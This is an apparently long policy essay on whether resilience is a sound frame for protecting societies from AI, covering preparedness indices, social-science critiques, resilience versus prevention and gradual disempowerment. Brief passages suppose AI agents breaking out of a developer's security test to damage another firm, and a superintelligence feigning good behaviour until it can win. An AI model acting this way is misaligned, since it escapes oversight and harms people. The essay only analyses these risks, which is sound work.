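One way around this is to track countries as their capacity changes. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, compared changes over time in 191 countries. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, say the result shows that higher scores prevented declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. This supports the index on a narrower outcome than deaths from COVID-19. Health workers can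 keep routine vaccination going even while a new virus spreads.

After allowing for income and corruption, Boyd, Baker and Wilson also found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 142 non-island jurisdictions, but that the score had no meaningful relationship with deaths on 47 islands. Outside the islands, a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Islands lost an average of 59 people per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many of them could close their borders.

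The same team's *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* lists Australia among the islands. In the Australian trial, Gandhi and colleagues therefore filled most of their chemical and biological table with an index that did not predict deaths from COVID-19 in countries like Australia. The index could do better for a deliberate chemical attack, because closed borders would not help against an attacker already inside the country, but nobody has shown that it does.

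The parts of the index that predicted best are also the least specific to disease. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the strongest correlation among the six main categories, −0.59, was for "risk environment", which includes effective government, inequality and public confidence. The correlation for government effectiveness alone was −0.60, compared with −0.12 for practising emergency plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. If AI-related shocks are similar, the state-capacity indicators in the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework may predict better than its specialised ones, but they would also be the hardest for a government to improve before the next attack.

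Research on individuals has also had trouble separating the effects of different protective factors. *A systematic review of individual, social, and societal resilience factors* (Schäfer, Supke and colleagues, 2024) covers 50 studies of people's mental health during pandemics, natural disasters, terrorist attacks and similar events in high-income countries. Higher income and feeling supported by others were associated with better mental health. These effects were smaller once studies controlled for people's social background and other resilience factors, and for many factors the findings were mixed. The review does not test scores for whole countries, and few of its studies looked at features of society. But if a protective factor's effect is hard to isolate among thousands of people, it will probably be harder to isolate among fewer than 200 countries.

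### What is a score for?

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, think critics are wrong to judge the indices by whether they predicted those outcomes. The indices are meant to show governments and donors which capacities are missing. Good laboratories and stockpiles are "necessary, but not sufficient", because a country also needs leaders who use them and a public that trusts its leaders. The United States had a high score but many deaths, and no one could have predicted from a review of its stockpiles that its president and its health experts would give conflicting advice.

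This is a good defence of checklists, but calling a capacity necessary implies that no country would do well without it. Several islands with poor scores kept deaths low, so at least some of the capacities were not necessary for a country that could shut its borders. A gap in the list is worth closing only if there is some reason, apart from its place on the list, to think closing it would reduce harm.

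Some of the Australian findings pass that test. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that Australia could improve its health stockpiles, its screening and training for chemical and biological threats, its government cybersecurity and its cyber workforce. Screening DNA orders and securing government computers would each make some attacks harder, regardless of the country's overall score.

Other uses need much more evidence. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust their safeguards to the preparedness of different countries, and might give less priority to some cyber abilities where resilience is high. For that, high scores would have to predict less harm. A list of gaps does not show that they do, and the record of the Global Health Security Index shows how hard this would be to establish.

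### What evidence from AI incidents would help?

To test a resilience score for AI, researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on how well each country reports it. Counts of reported AI incidents would have the same flaw as counts of reported COVID-19 deaths, because countries with good monitoring would look worse. The equivalent of excess deaths might be the hours people spent without electricity, card payments or hospital services, minus the hours normally lost in the same season. Researchers would also need to adjust for exposure, as Ledesma and colleagues did for age, because a country whose banks face ten times as many attacks may lose more money even if it defends each bank better.

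The most useful incident would be one that hit many countries at once. Suppose criminals used the same AI tool to exploit the same flaw in hospital software in 60 countries within a week. Researchers who had published coping scores the year before could check whether high-scoring countries restored their records sooner, and whether the scores predicted this better than national income alone. They would have to include countries where the attack failed, because studying only successful attacks would repeat the error that Boettiger and Hastings criticised in studies of past collapses.

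Even a shock on this scale might not provide enough cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.39, researchers need about 50 countries. If the true correlation is −0.2, they need about 194, which is nearly every country in the world. Hospitals, firms or cities would provide many more cases, and Gandhi and colleagues say their framework could apply to regions, cities and economic sectors. A score that worked for hospitals would still need separate testing before anyone used it to rank nations.

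Adaptive capacity would take longer to test than coping capacity, because it concerns what a society does between shocks. Researchers could test whether places with higher adaptation scores lose less the second time attackers use a similar method. They would need records of both attacks and of what changed between them. Gandhi and colleagues call for such monitoring, but they looked for evidence that the Australian government used AI incident databases and found none.

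## Does a theory built on ecosystems fit societies and AI?

A preparedness score treats a country as a single system that a shock can disturb, much as an ecologist treats a lake. Many social scientists doubt that societies are systems of this kind. If they are right, better indicators would not fix the score, because the problem would be in the theory behind it.

*Why resilience is unappealing to social science* (Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues, 2015) traces the doubt about whether resilience theory fits societies to six ideas the theory relies on: the system, its boundary, equilibria and thresholds, feedback, self-organisation, and function. Thorén, who devised the schema of S, D and I, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism does not come from people who think the word is useless.

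### Six borrowed ideas

Drawing a boundary around a lake is fairly easy because most of what affects the water happens within its catchment, but a port city has no such clear boundary. Its wages depend on shipping companies based abroad, its laws come from a capital elsewhere, and many of its residents support relatives in other countries. Two analysts could draw different boundaries around the city with equal justification and reach different verdicts on its resilience. The choice of boundary matters a great deal for AI. If a country relies on models trained by foreign companies, an analyst who leaves those companies outside the system can only ask how well the country copes with what they release. An analyst who includes them can also count changes to what they release among the system's possible responses.

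Even with an agreed boundary, it may be unclear what the system consists of. Thorén and Olsson discuss a 2015 analysis of New Orleans and Hurricane Katrina, in which Burton collected 98 of 130 variables that might be linked to resilience. Going by those variables, a resilient New Orleans would be a city of young, fit, well-educated English speakers who own houses and cars. The city could reach that profile by helping its residents or by replacing them, and the people it replaced would be unlikely to agree that New Orleans had become more resilient.

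Thresholds and feedback do exist in societies, and a bank run has both. Imagine a bank with enough cash to repay a fifth of its deposits. If customers ask for a tenth of the deposits, it pays them and carries on. But if they expect withdrawals to exceed a fifth, they all hurry to withdraw first and the bank fails. A government can stop the run by guaranteeing deposits, sometimes before it has spent anything. The bank's accounts are the same after the announcement, but the threshold has moved because people's beliefs have changed. Publishing an estimate of a social threshold can therefore make the estimate out of date, because people may change their expectations when they read it. A lake's threshold can also move, but not because the organisms in it learn of an estimate.

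Self-organisation is order that arises without anyone directing it, as when a forest grows back after a fire. Some social order arises in a similar way, as when drivers spread over other roads after a bridge closes. But much of it comes from parliaments, firms and trade unions, whose members argue about what to do and could have decided otherwise. According to *Double coupling* (2015), a paper on modelling social-ecological systems, frameworks that resilience researchers took from ecology, such as the adaptive cycle, reflect an assumption that social and ecological self-organisation are equivalent.

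The sociologist Debra Davidson raised a related worry in 2010, in *The Applicability of the Concept of Resilience to Social Systems*. She found resilience theory a compelling source of insight, but thought researchers could not readily apply it to social systems without more work on complexity and on agency, meaning people's ability to deliberate and choose. She was most concerned that the theory lacked an account of agency.

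Resilience researchers can answer part of this. Adaptive capacity and transformability, as Walker and colleagues define them, both involve people acting deliberately. But naming an ability does not explain when people will use it. Two towns with the same money, skills and warning may respond differently to losing their main employer to automation, because one has a mayor determined to reopen the old plant. (Whose choices prevail is also a question about power.)

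Function has been disputed the longest of the six. Functionalism, a leading approach in mid-twentieth-century sociology, explained an institution by what it contributes to the society around it, as a doctor might explain the heart by its pumping. Open Oregon's textbook *Theoretical Perspectives in Sociology* lists the usual objections. Functionalists describe a rather static society, struggle to account for change, and tend to assume that everything that persists serves a function, which is hard to accept of poverty or discrimination.

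Pumping blood explains why animals have hearts only because animals with weak hearts left fewer offspring. Societies seldom go through a similar process, so even if prisons keep a society stable, that does not explain why it has prisons, unless somebody built them for that purpose or societies without them died out.

Resilience researchers use the word "function" constantly, but often harmlessly. Saying that a power grid's function is to deliver electricity only describes what people use it for. Thorén and Olsson give the example of an economy that counts as resilient because it maintains its output while moving from one sector to another, which doesn't explain why the economy exists. The problem arises when a thing's function is used to explain why it exists or persists. Suppose somebody argues that human review of AI decisions will survive in banks because the financial system needs a safeguard.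 If banks actually keep their reviewers because a regulator requires it, repealing that requirement would remove them even if the financial system still needed the safeguard.

### How much do social scientists use it?

Olsson and colleagues also found that ecologists and environmental scientists use resilience theory more than researchers in five social sciences do. A count from the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, showed a similar pattern at around the same time. One journal, *Ecology and Society*, dominated the use of the concept in social science, and it is the main outlet of the Resilience Alliance, a network of resilience researchers. Another citation analysis found some shared understanding of resilience across fields, but the citations between fields were concentrated in a few disciplines and papers.

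Low use of a theory is weak evidence that it is wrong, since academics often ignore good ideas from other fields. But low use does matter for societal-resilience programmes, because social scientists learned most of what they know about unemployment, trust and elections without the theory. A government that wants to know whether retraining works should therefore not expect to find the answer in the resilience literature.

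### Are the models only tools?

Defenders can reply that people can model a society as a system without believing that it is one. An actuary can use a town's death rates to set workable insurance premiums without believing that its people are interchangeable. Scharte takes roughly this position, using the theory of complex adaptive systems (systems whose many parts adjust to one another) as an analytical tool. Scharte admits, however, that the theory's language comes from mathematics and computer science, where researchers use it to run simulations, and that people who borrow the words without the mathematics may misunderstand one another.

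Thorén (2021), in *Resilience in ecology and sustainability science*, shows how mathematics gave ecologists a reason to distinguish how much an ecosystem fluctuates from how likely it is to persist. In the mid-twentieth century nearly all prominent ecologists believed that more diverse ecosystems were more stable, and they often modelled ecosystems as food webs. In 1973 Robert May showed mathematically that more complex ecosystems could fluctuate more. Under Holling's distinction both sides can be right, because a diverse ecosystem may fluctuate more and still be more likely to persist. Researchers in sustainability science have had no such dispute to settle, and they regularly merge the two properties. Thorén cites a 2016 definition under which a resilient city must be able to "maintain or rapidly return to desired functions".

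Thorén still thinks the concept is useful as a source of research questions and hypotheses that connect different fields. That seems right, and it puts a reasonable limit on the reply about tools. Insurers trust an actuary's tables because they can compare them with the deaths that follow. Galaz and colleagues need ecological theory mainly to suggest that simplified farmland may fail in a drought, which researchers can then check in the field. Kasirzadeh's conclusion is about civilisation as a whole, and nobody has anything to compare a model of its collapse with. Calling the model a tool therefore does not help much until someone can say how well it works.

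Olsson and colleagues prefer using several theories side by side to having one that covers everything. They argue that cooperation between the fields is held back by the ambition to unify them and by incommensurability, which means that concepts from one theory do not translate into another. In research on job losses from AI, their approach might have economists study wages, sociologists study the effects on communities, and political scientists study how displaced workers vote. Separate studies can miss effects that pass from one field to another, for instance if displaced workers elect a government that cuts the retraining budget. But researchers can investigate that link without a theory of society as a single system.

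### A disturbance that people make themselves

AI is an unusual disturbance. Thorén and Olsson note that a disturbance to a real system usually exists independently of that system. For example, a meteorologist can describe a hurricane's wind speed and path without mentioning the town it hits. AI is much harder to describe without mentioning the society it disturbs, because people in that society build it, decide where to use it and keep changing what it does.

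The theory can still apply to AI. The budworm is also part of the system it disturbs, since it lives in the forest it devastates and its outbreaks depend on the age of the trees. Thorén and Olsson require only that what defines the system's identity be separate from what the disturbance changes. Choosing the wrong property to preserve can break this rule. Suppose the property is public debate as it is now, and AI programs come to write half of what people read and summarise the rest. Nobody could say whether debate had absorbed the disturbance or turned into it. If the property is instead that officials count votes accurately and defeated candidates leave office, an observer can check it however much AI the campaigns used.

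The size of an AI disturbance also depends on how resilient people think they are. A hospital that uses AI for 20 per cent of its work, and has enough trained staff to do 30 per cent by hand, can get through a complete failure of the AI. If this reassures the managers and they extend AI to 40 per cent of the work, the next complete failure will be more than the staff can handle. The staff can still take over 30 per cent, but the hospital's own decision has doubled the loss it faces. If the staff also lose practice, as Pendleton and colleagues fear for infrastructure, they will be able to take over less of the work even as the potential loss grows. A finding that the hospital is resilient to AI failure therefore holds only while it uses AI in the same way.

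Some disturbances also respond to the defences against them. An attacker, unlike a drought, might look for the weakest target. Suppose a water company's network has two entrances, and attackers succeed in 30 per cent of attempts through the first and 10 per cent through the second. Attackers who do not know this try both equally often and succeed 20 per cent of the time. The company then moves its security staff to the first entrance, which lowers the success rate there to 5 per cent but raises it to 25 per cent at the second. If the attackers kept trying both equally often, they would succeed 15 per cent of the time. Once they learn which entrance is easier and use only that one, they succeed 25 per cent of the time.

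Moving the staff was still worthwhile, because attackers who had learned about the old arrangement could have reached 30 per cent. But a forecast based on the attackers' past behaviour would have been far too optimistic. Ecologists see a slower version of this problem when insects evolve resistance to pesticides over many generations. A criminal with an AI model, or an AI agent pursuing a goal, may try another entrance the same afternoon. To measure resilience against such opponents, an assessor has to hire people who will keep attacking and changing their methods, because records of past attacks are not enough.

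### Harms that leave nothing to recover

Recovery and adaptation, two of the four functions of resilience in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, assume that society survives. Human extinction would make both impossible, and some people fear that a permanent loss of control over AI would too.

This is a serious problem for engineering resilience, which measures how fast a system recovers, because a system that never recovers has no speed to measure. It is less of a problem for ecological resilience, where the safe margin in the fish model is the largest loss that still allows recovery. For AI, the equivalent is the largest shock humanity could take before some point of no return. But a margin helps only if it was built in advance, and if a single shock exceeds it, nobody can learn from the mistake.

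A small calculation shows how much depends on the unrecoverable part. Suppose that over some period a society faces a 0.2 chance of a harm it can recover from, with a loss of 10, and a 0.01 chance of one it cannot recover from, with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is each loss multiplied by its chance, added together:

0.2 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 2 + 10 = 12

If better resilience halves the first loss, the expected loss is 11. Even perfect recovery from the first harm would leave it at 10. Halving the chance of the second harm would reduce it to 7. In the next table, the second harm changes and the first stays the same.

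| Unrecoverable harm | Expected loss | With the recoverable loss halved | With the unrecoverable chance halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance 0.01, loss 1,000 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Chance 0.002, loss 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance 0.0001, loss 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.05 |
| Chance 0.01, loss 100 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chance 0.01, loss 100,000 | 1,002 | 1,001 | 502 |

If the two measures cost the same, prevention is better when the unrecoverable harm adds more to the total than the recoverable harm does, and resilience is better when it adds less. If the unrecoverable loss is 1,000, the two measures are equally good when the chance of that loss is 0.002.

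Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI policy. They think the probabilities have no sound basis, and in the table, lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 is enough to reverse the ranking. They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later resolved the matter. Some people assign an infinite loss to extinction, in which case any chance above zero outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that calculations with infinities tend to produce absurd results.

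These are good reasons not to trust the number 12. But a government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to divide its money, and the division will suit some values of the chance better than others. The calculation helps identify those values.

Advocates of resilience have a better reply: in the calculation, resilience reduces only the smaller harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want it to reduce both the likelihood that a shock causes harm and the severity of that harm. Many catastrophes also begin as something smaller. Suppose that every unrecoverable harm starts as a recoverable one, and that one in twenty recoverable harms becomes unrecoverable. The chance of unrecoverable harm is still 0.2 × 1/20 = 0.01, so the expected loss is the same as before. But if good detection and containment halve both the loss from recoverable harms and the share that become unrecoverable, the expected loss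 falls to 1 + 5 = 6, slightly better than the 7 that prevention achieved.

Most likely, only some unrecoverable harms would start this way. Let s be the share of the unrecoverable risk that passes through a smaller harm first. Resilience then leaves an expected loss of 1 + 10(1 − s/2), or 11 − 5s, which is below 7 only if s is greater than 0.8. Much of the argument about AI is about s. People who worry about superintelligence fear a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, so there would be no small incident to contain and s would be close to 0. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts it with more, and they think advances in AI help people detect deception as well as enable it. On their view, most failures would show up early, so s would be close to 1.

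### Resilience or prevention?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the two sides to compromise, because the sides disagree about which future to prepare for. They write that defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who misuse ordinary AI means preventing that concentration. The conflict affects only one of their four groups of resilience policies, the one that includes open release and more competition, because they expect the other three to help whatever AI becomes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after the essay, they admit that they had presented resilience mainly as a response to possible catastrophes, and say it also matters for harms that are more spread out.

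Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of their forecast but reject their view of AI as a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and answers yes. Anyone who agrees with oliviahelens can still accept the policies that should help in any future, but has less reason to accept those that depend on AI resembling past technologies.

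The two sides disagree about fewer measures than their positions suggest. Faster software patching and earlier detection of disease reduce the recoverable harm without making an unrecoverable one more likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope for agreement on such measures. The dispute is about measures that might reduce one risk and raise the other, such as open release of models. In the first row of the table, raising the chance of the unrecoverable harm from 0.01 to 0.011 would add 1 to the expected loss, cancelling the gain from halving the recoverable risk. Restrictions can also backfire, since a market with few models has more single points of failure. But a restriction that halved the chance of the unrecoverable harm would have to raise the chance of the recoverable one from 0.2 to 0.7 to cancel its gain. If the chance of the unrecoverable harm were 0.0001 instead, even a slight rise in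 the recoverable risk would outweigh the restriction's benefit.

Suppose AI agents break out of a security test at their developer and damage another firm's systems, and the firm notices within days and restores its files. Advocates of resilience could say that people caught the harm while it was still containable. Advocates of prevention could reply that one such case offers little reassurance about a system that could hide for longer.

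They could add that the agents did the damage during a test, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to come to light before much is at stake. Part of the response would depend on the developer, which could shut the agents down because it was running them. If the agents ran on a model that anyone could download, the firm could still repair its defences, but no single company could shut down every copy.

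## Does resilience favour keeping things as they are?

Advocates of resilience and advocates of prevention disagree about how to protect society from AI, but both start from the aim of protecting it, and some critics object to that. Resilience is the ability to keep some property through a disturbance, so a government that tries to build resilience commits itself to keeping something. If it calls persistence good without asking what persists, it endorses present arrangements, including their faults.

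In *From Resilience to Resourcefulness*, MacKinnon and Derickson (2012) criticise how policymakers and activists apply resilience to places. They argue that the ecological concept becomes conservative when people use it to think about social relations. Unlike a forest, a poor mining town contains people who may well want a different economy from the one a recovery plan would restore.

Newton, in *Biodiversity Risks of Adopting Resilience as a Policy Goal* (2016), found a similar problem in conservation. Policies almost always treat resilience as good, yet a degraded ecosystem can sometimes withstand disturbance better than a healthier one. A manager who aimed only for resilience might therefore prefer the degraded one. Newton's main example is official guidance on making England's woodlands, including ancient ones, more resilient. The Forestry Commission advised owners to manage broadleaved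 woods for timber quality and yield, to mix in trees from up to five degrees of latitude further south, and to consider planting species new to English forests. Newton argues that this would harm the many species that depend on native trees, and that resilience to climate change had become a pretext for ordinary commercial forestry.

The guidance would change the woods a great deal, so the problem here is not simple resistance to change. In Thorén's terms, the system S is a wood, the disturbance D is a warmer climate, and the property I seems to be the supply of timber. Newton would have chosen the native species as I. Foresters may sincerely believe that many local trees will fail in the heat, and Newton does not show otherwise. But the word "resilient" in the guidance's title makes a choice between timber and wildlife look like a technical matter. Sinclair (2016) replied in *Getting the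 Best out of "Resilience" as a Conservation Policy Goal* that even an ill-defined term encourages policymakers to think deeply about ecosystems. That is a benefit only if they also consider which features of the ecosystem they are trying to keep.

### Bad things can be resilient

Resilience researchers, including Walker and colleagues, usually answer the charge by saying that resilience is not always good. Common Dreams' *What Is Resilience?* (2013) gives dictatorships and saline landscapes as examples of undesirable systems that can be very resilient. A polluted lake is another, since it may stay murky for years after farmers cut back on fertiliser.

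The fish model includes such a case. A collapsed stock, at x = 0, is stable, like a healthy one, because a few fish added to an empty lake will die out unless they bring the stock above the threshold a. The collapsed state therefore also has a safe margin, equal to a. The slow pressure that shrinks the healthy state's margin widens that of the collapsed state, from 0.4 to 0.75 in system B. An ecologist could correctly say that the collapsed state has become more resilient without meaning that it is desirable.

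Thorén and Olsson defend the same view with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Evaluative words such as "good" give people a reason to act, but whether they apply depends on a person's values. Whether descriptive words such as "small" apply depends on the facts, and they give no reason to act. Some words, such as "courage", both describe how a person behaves and praise it. Thorén and Olsson conclude that resilience is a descriptive concept, because courage is always admirable in itself, even when it leads to harm, whereas resilience simply makes oppression worse.

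Cañizares, Copeland and Doorn (2021), in *Making Sense of Resilience*, reject this conclusion. They ask why anyone should care about building resilience if it is not normative. They compare it to efficiency, which people value as a means to other ends. Efficiency makes a way of distributing wealth better, but it makes a killer worse. On their account, a word can express a value even if the thing it describes sometimes serves bad ends.

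Much of this dispute is about how to classify words like "efficient". Both sides accept that a resilient society may be unjust, so neither would accept that an arrangement is worth keeping because it is resilient. The defence succeeds for the concept of resilience, but it is much weaker for a policy that aims for "more resilience", because such a policy already treats resilience as desirable.

Cañizares and colleagues also point out that Holling used resilience to attack established practice. In the 1970s many managers of forests and fisheries tried to extract as much of one resource as they could sustain, and treated everything else as a nuisance to remove. Suppressing every forest fire, for example, lets dead wood pile up until a fire starts that nobody can control. Holling also criticised successful management agencies for becoming so specialised and bureaucratic that they closed off alternatives.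 Galaz and colleagues use resilience in the same way when they warn that AI could entrench industrial farming. The charge of conservatism has little force against their analysis, because they object to the existing order in agriculture.

### Does transformation answer the charge?

Defenders can also point to transformability, since a theory that sometimes supports radical change does not seem to favour the status quo. But adding transformation to the definition of resilience leaves almost nothing that could count as a failure.

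Suppose a call centre employs most of a town's workers, and the company plans to replace them with AI. If the town persuades the company to keep its staff, the town has persisted. If the workers retrain as carers, it has adapted. If most of them leave and outsiders buy the empty houses as holiday homes, it has transformed. If all three outcomes count as resilience, the mayor cannot use the definition to decide what to avoid. In general, if a system counts as resilient when it either keeps I or becomes a different kind of system, then any system that loses I but survives in some form counts as resilient.

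Walker and colleagues' wording offers some protection because it requires people to create the new system. The Zimbabwean ranchers did so when they took down their fences and turned to wildlife, but the call-centre workers who left because they could not pay their rent did not. A second safeguard is to state in advance what the transformation has to preserve, which for the ranchers might be a living from their land. The claim that they transformed successfully could then have turned out false, for instance if the conservancies had gone bankrupt.

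The second safeguard also brings the original charge back, because something still has to persist. Folke and colleagues expect smaller systems to change so that a larger one can continue, and critics may object to the larger one. Thorén and Olsson discuss the Swedish town of Kiruna, whose inhabitants have to move because of the mine on which the town was built. The Arctic Council's 2016 *Arctic Resilience Report* said that their "ability and willingness to move" demonstrated resilience. The mining continues while the town changes, and whether that is a success depends on whether the mining is worth the move. Measuring the inhabitants' flexibility cannot settle that question.

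Members of the Resilience Alliance have sometimes instead defined resilience to exclude transformation. Cañizares and colleagues quote one such definition, in which a resilient system maintains essentially the same functions and continues "to develop along a particular trajectory". This keeps the concept clear but makes MacKinnon and Derickson's description accurate. A society that had begun to hand its decisions over to machines, and continued to do so through every crisis, could meet this definition.

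The two defences therefore do not combine well. Resilience without transformation is a precise property that a policymaker has no general reason to maximise. Adding transformation lets the theory recommend change, but it then needs a separate account of which changes are good.

Haynes, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *The contribution of a complex systems-based approach to progressive social resilience*, write about mental health, where critics complain that resilience teaches people to cope with poverty and isolation. They favour a view in which resilience includes changing the source of the adversity, as when a community organises against the closure of its day centres. In Thorén's terms, the transformation is then in D, and S stays much as it was.

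This answers the charge of passivity. But being able to stop a disturbance is different from being able to withstand it, and a society may have one ability without the other. For example, a country might be able to ban AI systems from deciding benefit claims but have no way to run its welfare offices if those systems failed overnight. An assessment that counts both abilities as "resilience" should at least score them separately.

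### Adaptation or collapse?

Even without transformation, someone has to decide what a community must keep. Thorén and Olsson's imagined coastal community had either collapsed or adapted depending on the choice of I, and research on real migrations includes similar cases. In 2000 the geographer Neil Adger treated seasonal or circular migration as a sign of resilience, but wrote that the displacement of a population often indicates that social resilience has broken down. In 2006 McLeman and Smit argued that even the exodus after the Dust Bowl, the drought and dust storms that ruined farms on the American plains in the 1930s, was an adaptation to a changing climate.

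The two sides could agree on how many people left, where they settled and what they earned there, and still disagree about whether their communities were resilient.

Whether the choice of I is always a value judgement depends on whether a system such as a community can have more than one acceptable description. Systems monism, as Thorén and Olsson call it, allows only one. A researcher who says that a displaced community survived is then reporting a fact, but has to defend a strong claim about what communities essentially are. Systems pluralism allows several, and the researcher chooses between them partly according to what seems important. Thorén and Olsson find pluralism more convincing for societies, though they do not think every description is equally good.

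Thorén and Olsson's clearest case is the Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe. If being Sámi mainly means herding reindeer, their resilience is low, because other people's economic interests have reduced their access to grazing land. If it is mainly about language, they are resilient, because governments have recognised their languages and the number of speakers is growing. The *Arctic Resilience Report* included "when necessary transform" in its definition of resilience. Thorén and Olsson observe that a herder could read this as advice to stop fighting for grazing rights.

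AI raises the same question about many occupations. If machines translate ten times as much text as people used to, and most translators lose their jobs, translation has flourished as a service but collapsed as a profession. Researchers can count texts and translators, but those counts don't show whether a government should have protected the service or the profession.

Thorén and Olsson's main worry is that talk of resilience can make such a choice look like a scientific finding. How serious this is depends on how much people disagree about I. Keeping the water supply running also expresses a value, but almost nobody contests it, so a study of a water company's resilience to AI failure can leave the value unstated with little harm. The problem is much more serious for judgements about the resilience of an economy or a democracy, because people have long disagreed about what those should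 be like.

### What AI programmes keep

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* shows how transformation can become less visible in an assessment. Gandhi and his co-authors note that other researchers often separate transformative capacity, which can involve fundamental institutional change, from adaptive capacity. They also recognise a tension between preserving a system and changing it. For now, though, they include transformation under adaptive capacity.

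A single score for a country's ability to protect its institutions and its ability to replace them can hide a weakness, just as averaging coping and adaptation can. A country with excellent planning and security standards might score well for adaptive capacity because it can protect its present institutions, even if it could hardly replace them once AI had made them unworkable.

The prototype does suggest some indicators of transformation. For cyberattacks, these are active cyber defence, AI-driven threat prediction and continuous training. For chemical and biological attacks, they are AI-enabled monitoring and forecasting, and AI-enabled updates to the screening of DNA orders. Three of the five involve using more AI, and none concerns a society's ability to change which AI systems companies build or where people use them. Leaving this out is reasonable in a framework about specific attacks,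 since a hospital under attack needs better defences whatever the future of AI should be, but it would be a serious omission in an assessment of how well a society can cope with AI as a whole.

Societal-resilience programmes have a built-in tendency to leave the direction of AI development unchanged. Adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues define it, takes an AI system and its spread as given. Suppose a labour ministry expects AI to eliminate 10 per cent of jobs and sets up enough retraining places for everyone affected. It has treated the forecast as something it cannot change. If the government could bring the figure down to 5 per cent by taxing employment less and automation more, a good plan would compare the cost of doing that with the cost of retraining. A programme that considers only retraining preserves the present direction of AI development, although nobody chose that direction.

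Bernardi and colleagues largely avoid the criticism that resilience favours keeping things as they are, because they treat adaptation as a complement to controls on AI and want companies to release their most capable systems in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on controls, but they want more competition in an industry that a few companies might otherwise dominate, so their programme is not simply conservative either.

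Some programmes are conservative on purpose. Bernardi and colleagues propose limiting automation in important decisions until AI systems have proved trustworthy, so that people keep their current ability to make and correct those decisions. Calling this a bias towards the status quo is not an objection unless the critic can say why people should give up that ability.

Such a programme still has to define carefully what it is keeping. Suppose that a benefits office requires a person to approve every decision an AI system recommends, and that each official has 300 cases in an eight-hour day, or 96 seconds per case. The office has preserved human control if that means a human signature on every decision, but it has probably lost it if that means a human judgement that could have gone the other way, even though its procedures look the same.

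### An economy that passes the test

The hardest case for resilience is one in which every institution keeps working while people gradually lose influence over all of them. Jan Kulveit and several co-authors called this danger gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Losses of influence in one area can also make it harder to resist losses in another. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way without any sudden seizure of power.

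Kasirzadeh's accumulation account also begins with gradual harm, but it ends in an obvious collapse. Gradual disempowerment might involve no collapse, and most of the usual economic measures could improve throughout.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year. Workers receive 60 per cent of this as wages, and the owners of land, buildings and machines receive the other 40 per cent. Over twenty years AI takes over much of the work. Output rises to 110, but the workers' share falls to 20 per cent. Their income falls from 60 units to 22, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 88.

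If the share falls evenly, by two percentage points a year, and output grows steadily, wages drop by less than 3 per cent in the first year. Output never shrinks. If a banking crisis did cut it by 5 per cent along the way and it recovered within months, an assessor watching output would take the quick recovery as further evidence of resilience. The economy has kept its output through a very large disturbance, but most people have lost the wages they lived on.

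One reply is that the government could tax the owners and pay the workers. A payment of 38 would restore the workers' income to 60, and funding it would take about 43 per cent of what the owners now receive. The next table assumes that this tax does not reduce output and workers start with no income except wages.

| Property that has to persist | Before | After | After, with a payment of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
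| Output | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 22 | 60 |
| Workers' income from wages | 60 | 22 | 22 |

The payment solves the problem for anyone who cares only about income, and people who dislike their jobs might be delighted with it, but it does not solve the problem that Kulveit and his co-authors raise. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, whereas a government pays benefits only while it chooses to. With a flat tax on all income, the share of government revenue that comes from wages would have fallen from 60 to 20 per cent, so the government would depend much less on workers. Voters might still protect the payment, if elections continued to decide such matters.

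Workers could also own some of the machines and so share in the owners' gains, but they would need to own about 79 per cent of all the land, buildings and machines to be as well off as before. If they owned a share k, their income would be 60 + 40k at the start and 22 + 88k at the end, and these are equal when k = 38/48.

These numbers illustrate how an economy can be resilient in one respect and fail in another. They are not evidence that AI will have this effect, and workers' share might fall much less or not at all. If it did fall this way, an assessment that included wages, household income and the share of public revenue that comes from ordinary people could detect the change within a few years, while one that covered only output and recovery times would show success for two decades.

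### When the new arrangement is hard to leave

If people in this economy eventually want their influence back, the new arrangement may by then be resilient itself. Cañizares and colleagues describe a lock-in as a course of development that reinforces its own causes and obstructs alternatives. They give the example of the fossil fuel industry, which is hard to dismantle because so many other industries, skills, laws and habits have grown up around it. An economy that runs on AI could become locked in as firms lose the staff who knew how to do the work and the owners of AI systems gain the money to influence legislation.

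The fish model roughly illustrates how delay would make recovery harder. Suppose x now stands for people's influence over the economy and the state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and follows the same equation. If influence has fallen to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4, people have to regain a little more than 0.1 before influence begins to recover by itself. If lost skills and new dependencies have raised the threshold to 0.75 during the delay, people have to regain more than 0.45. Nobody has shown that human influence has a threshold of this kind. Without one, every loss might still be reversible, but each reversal would take as much effort as the last.

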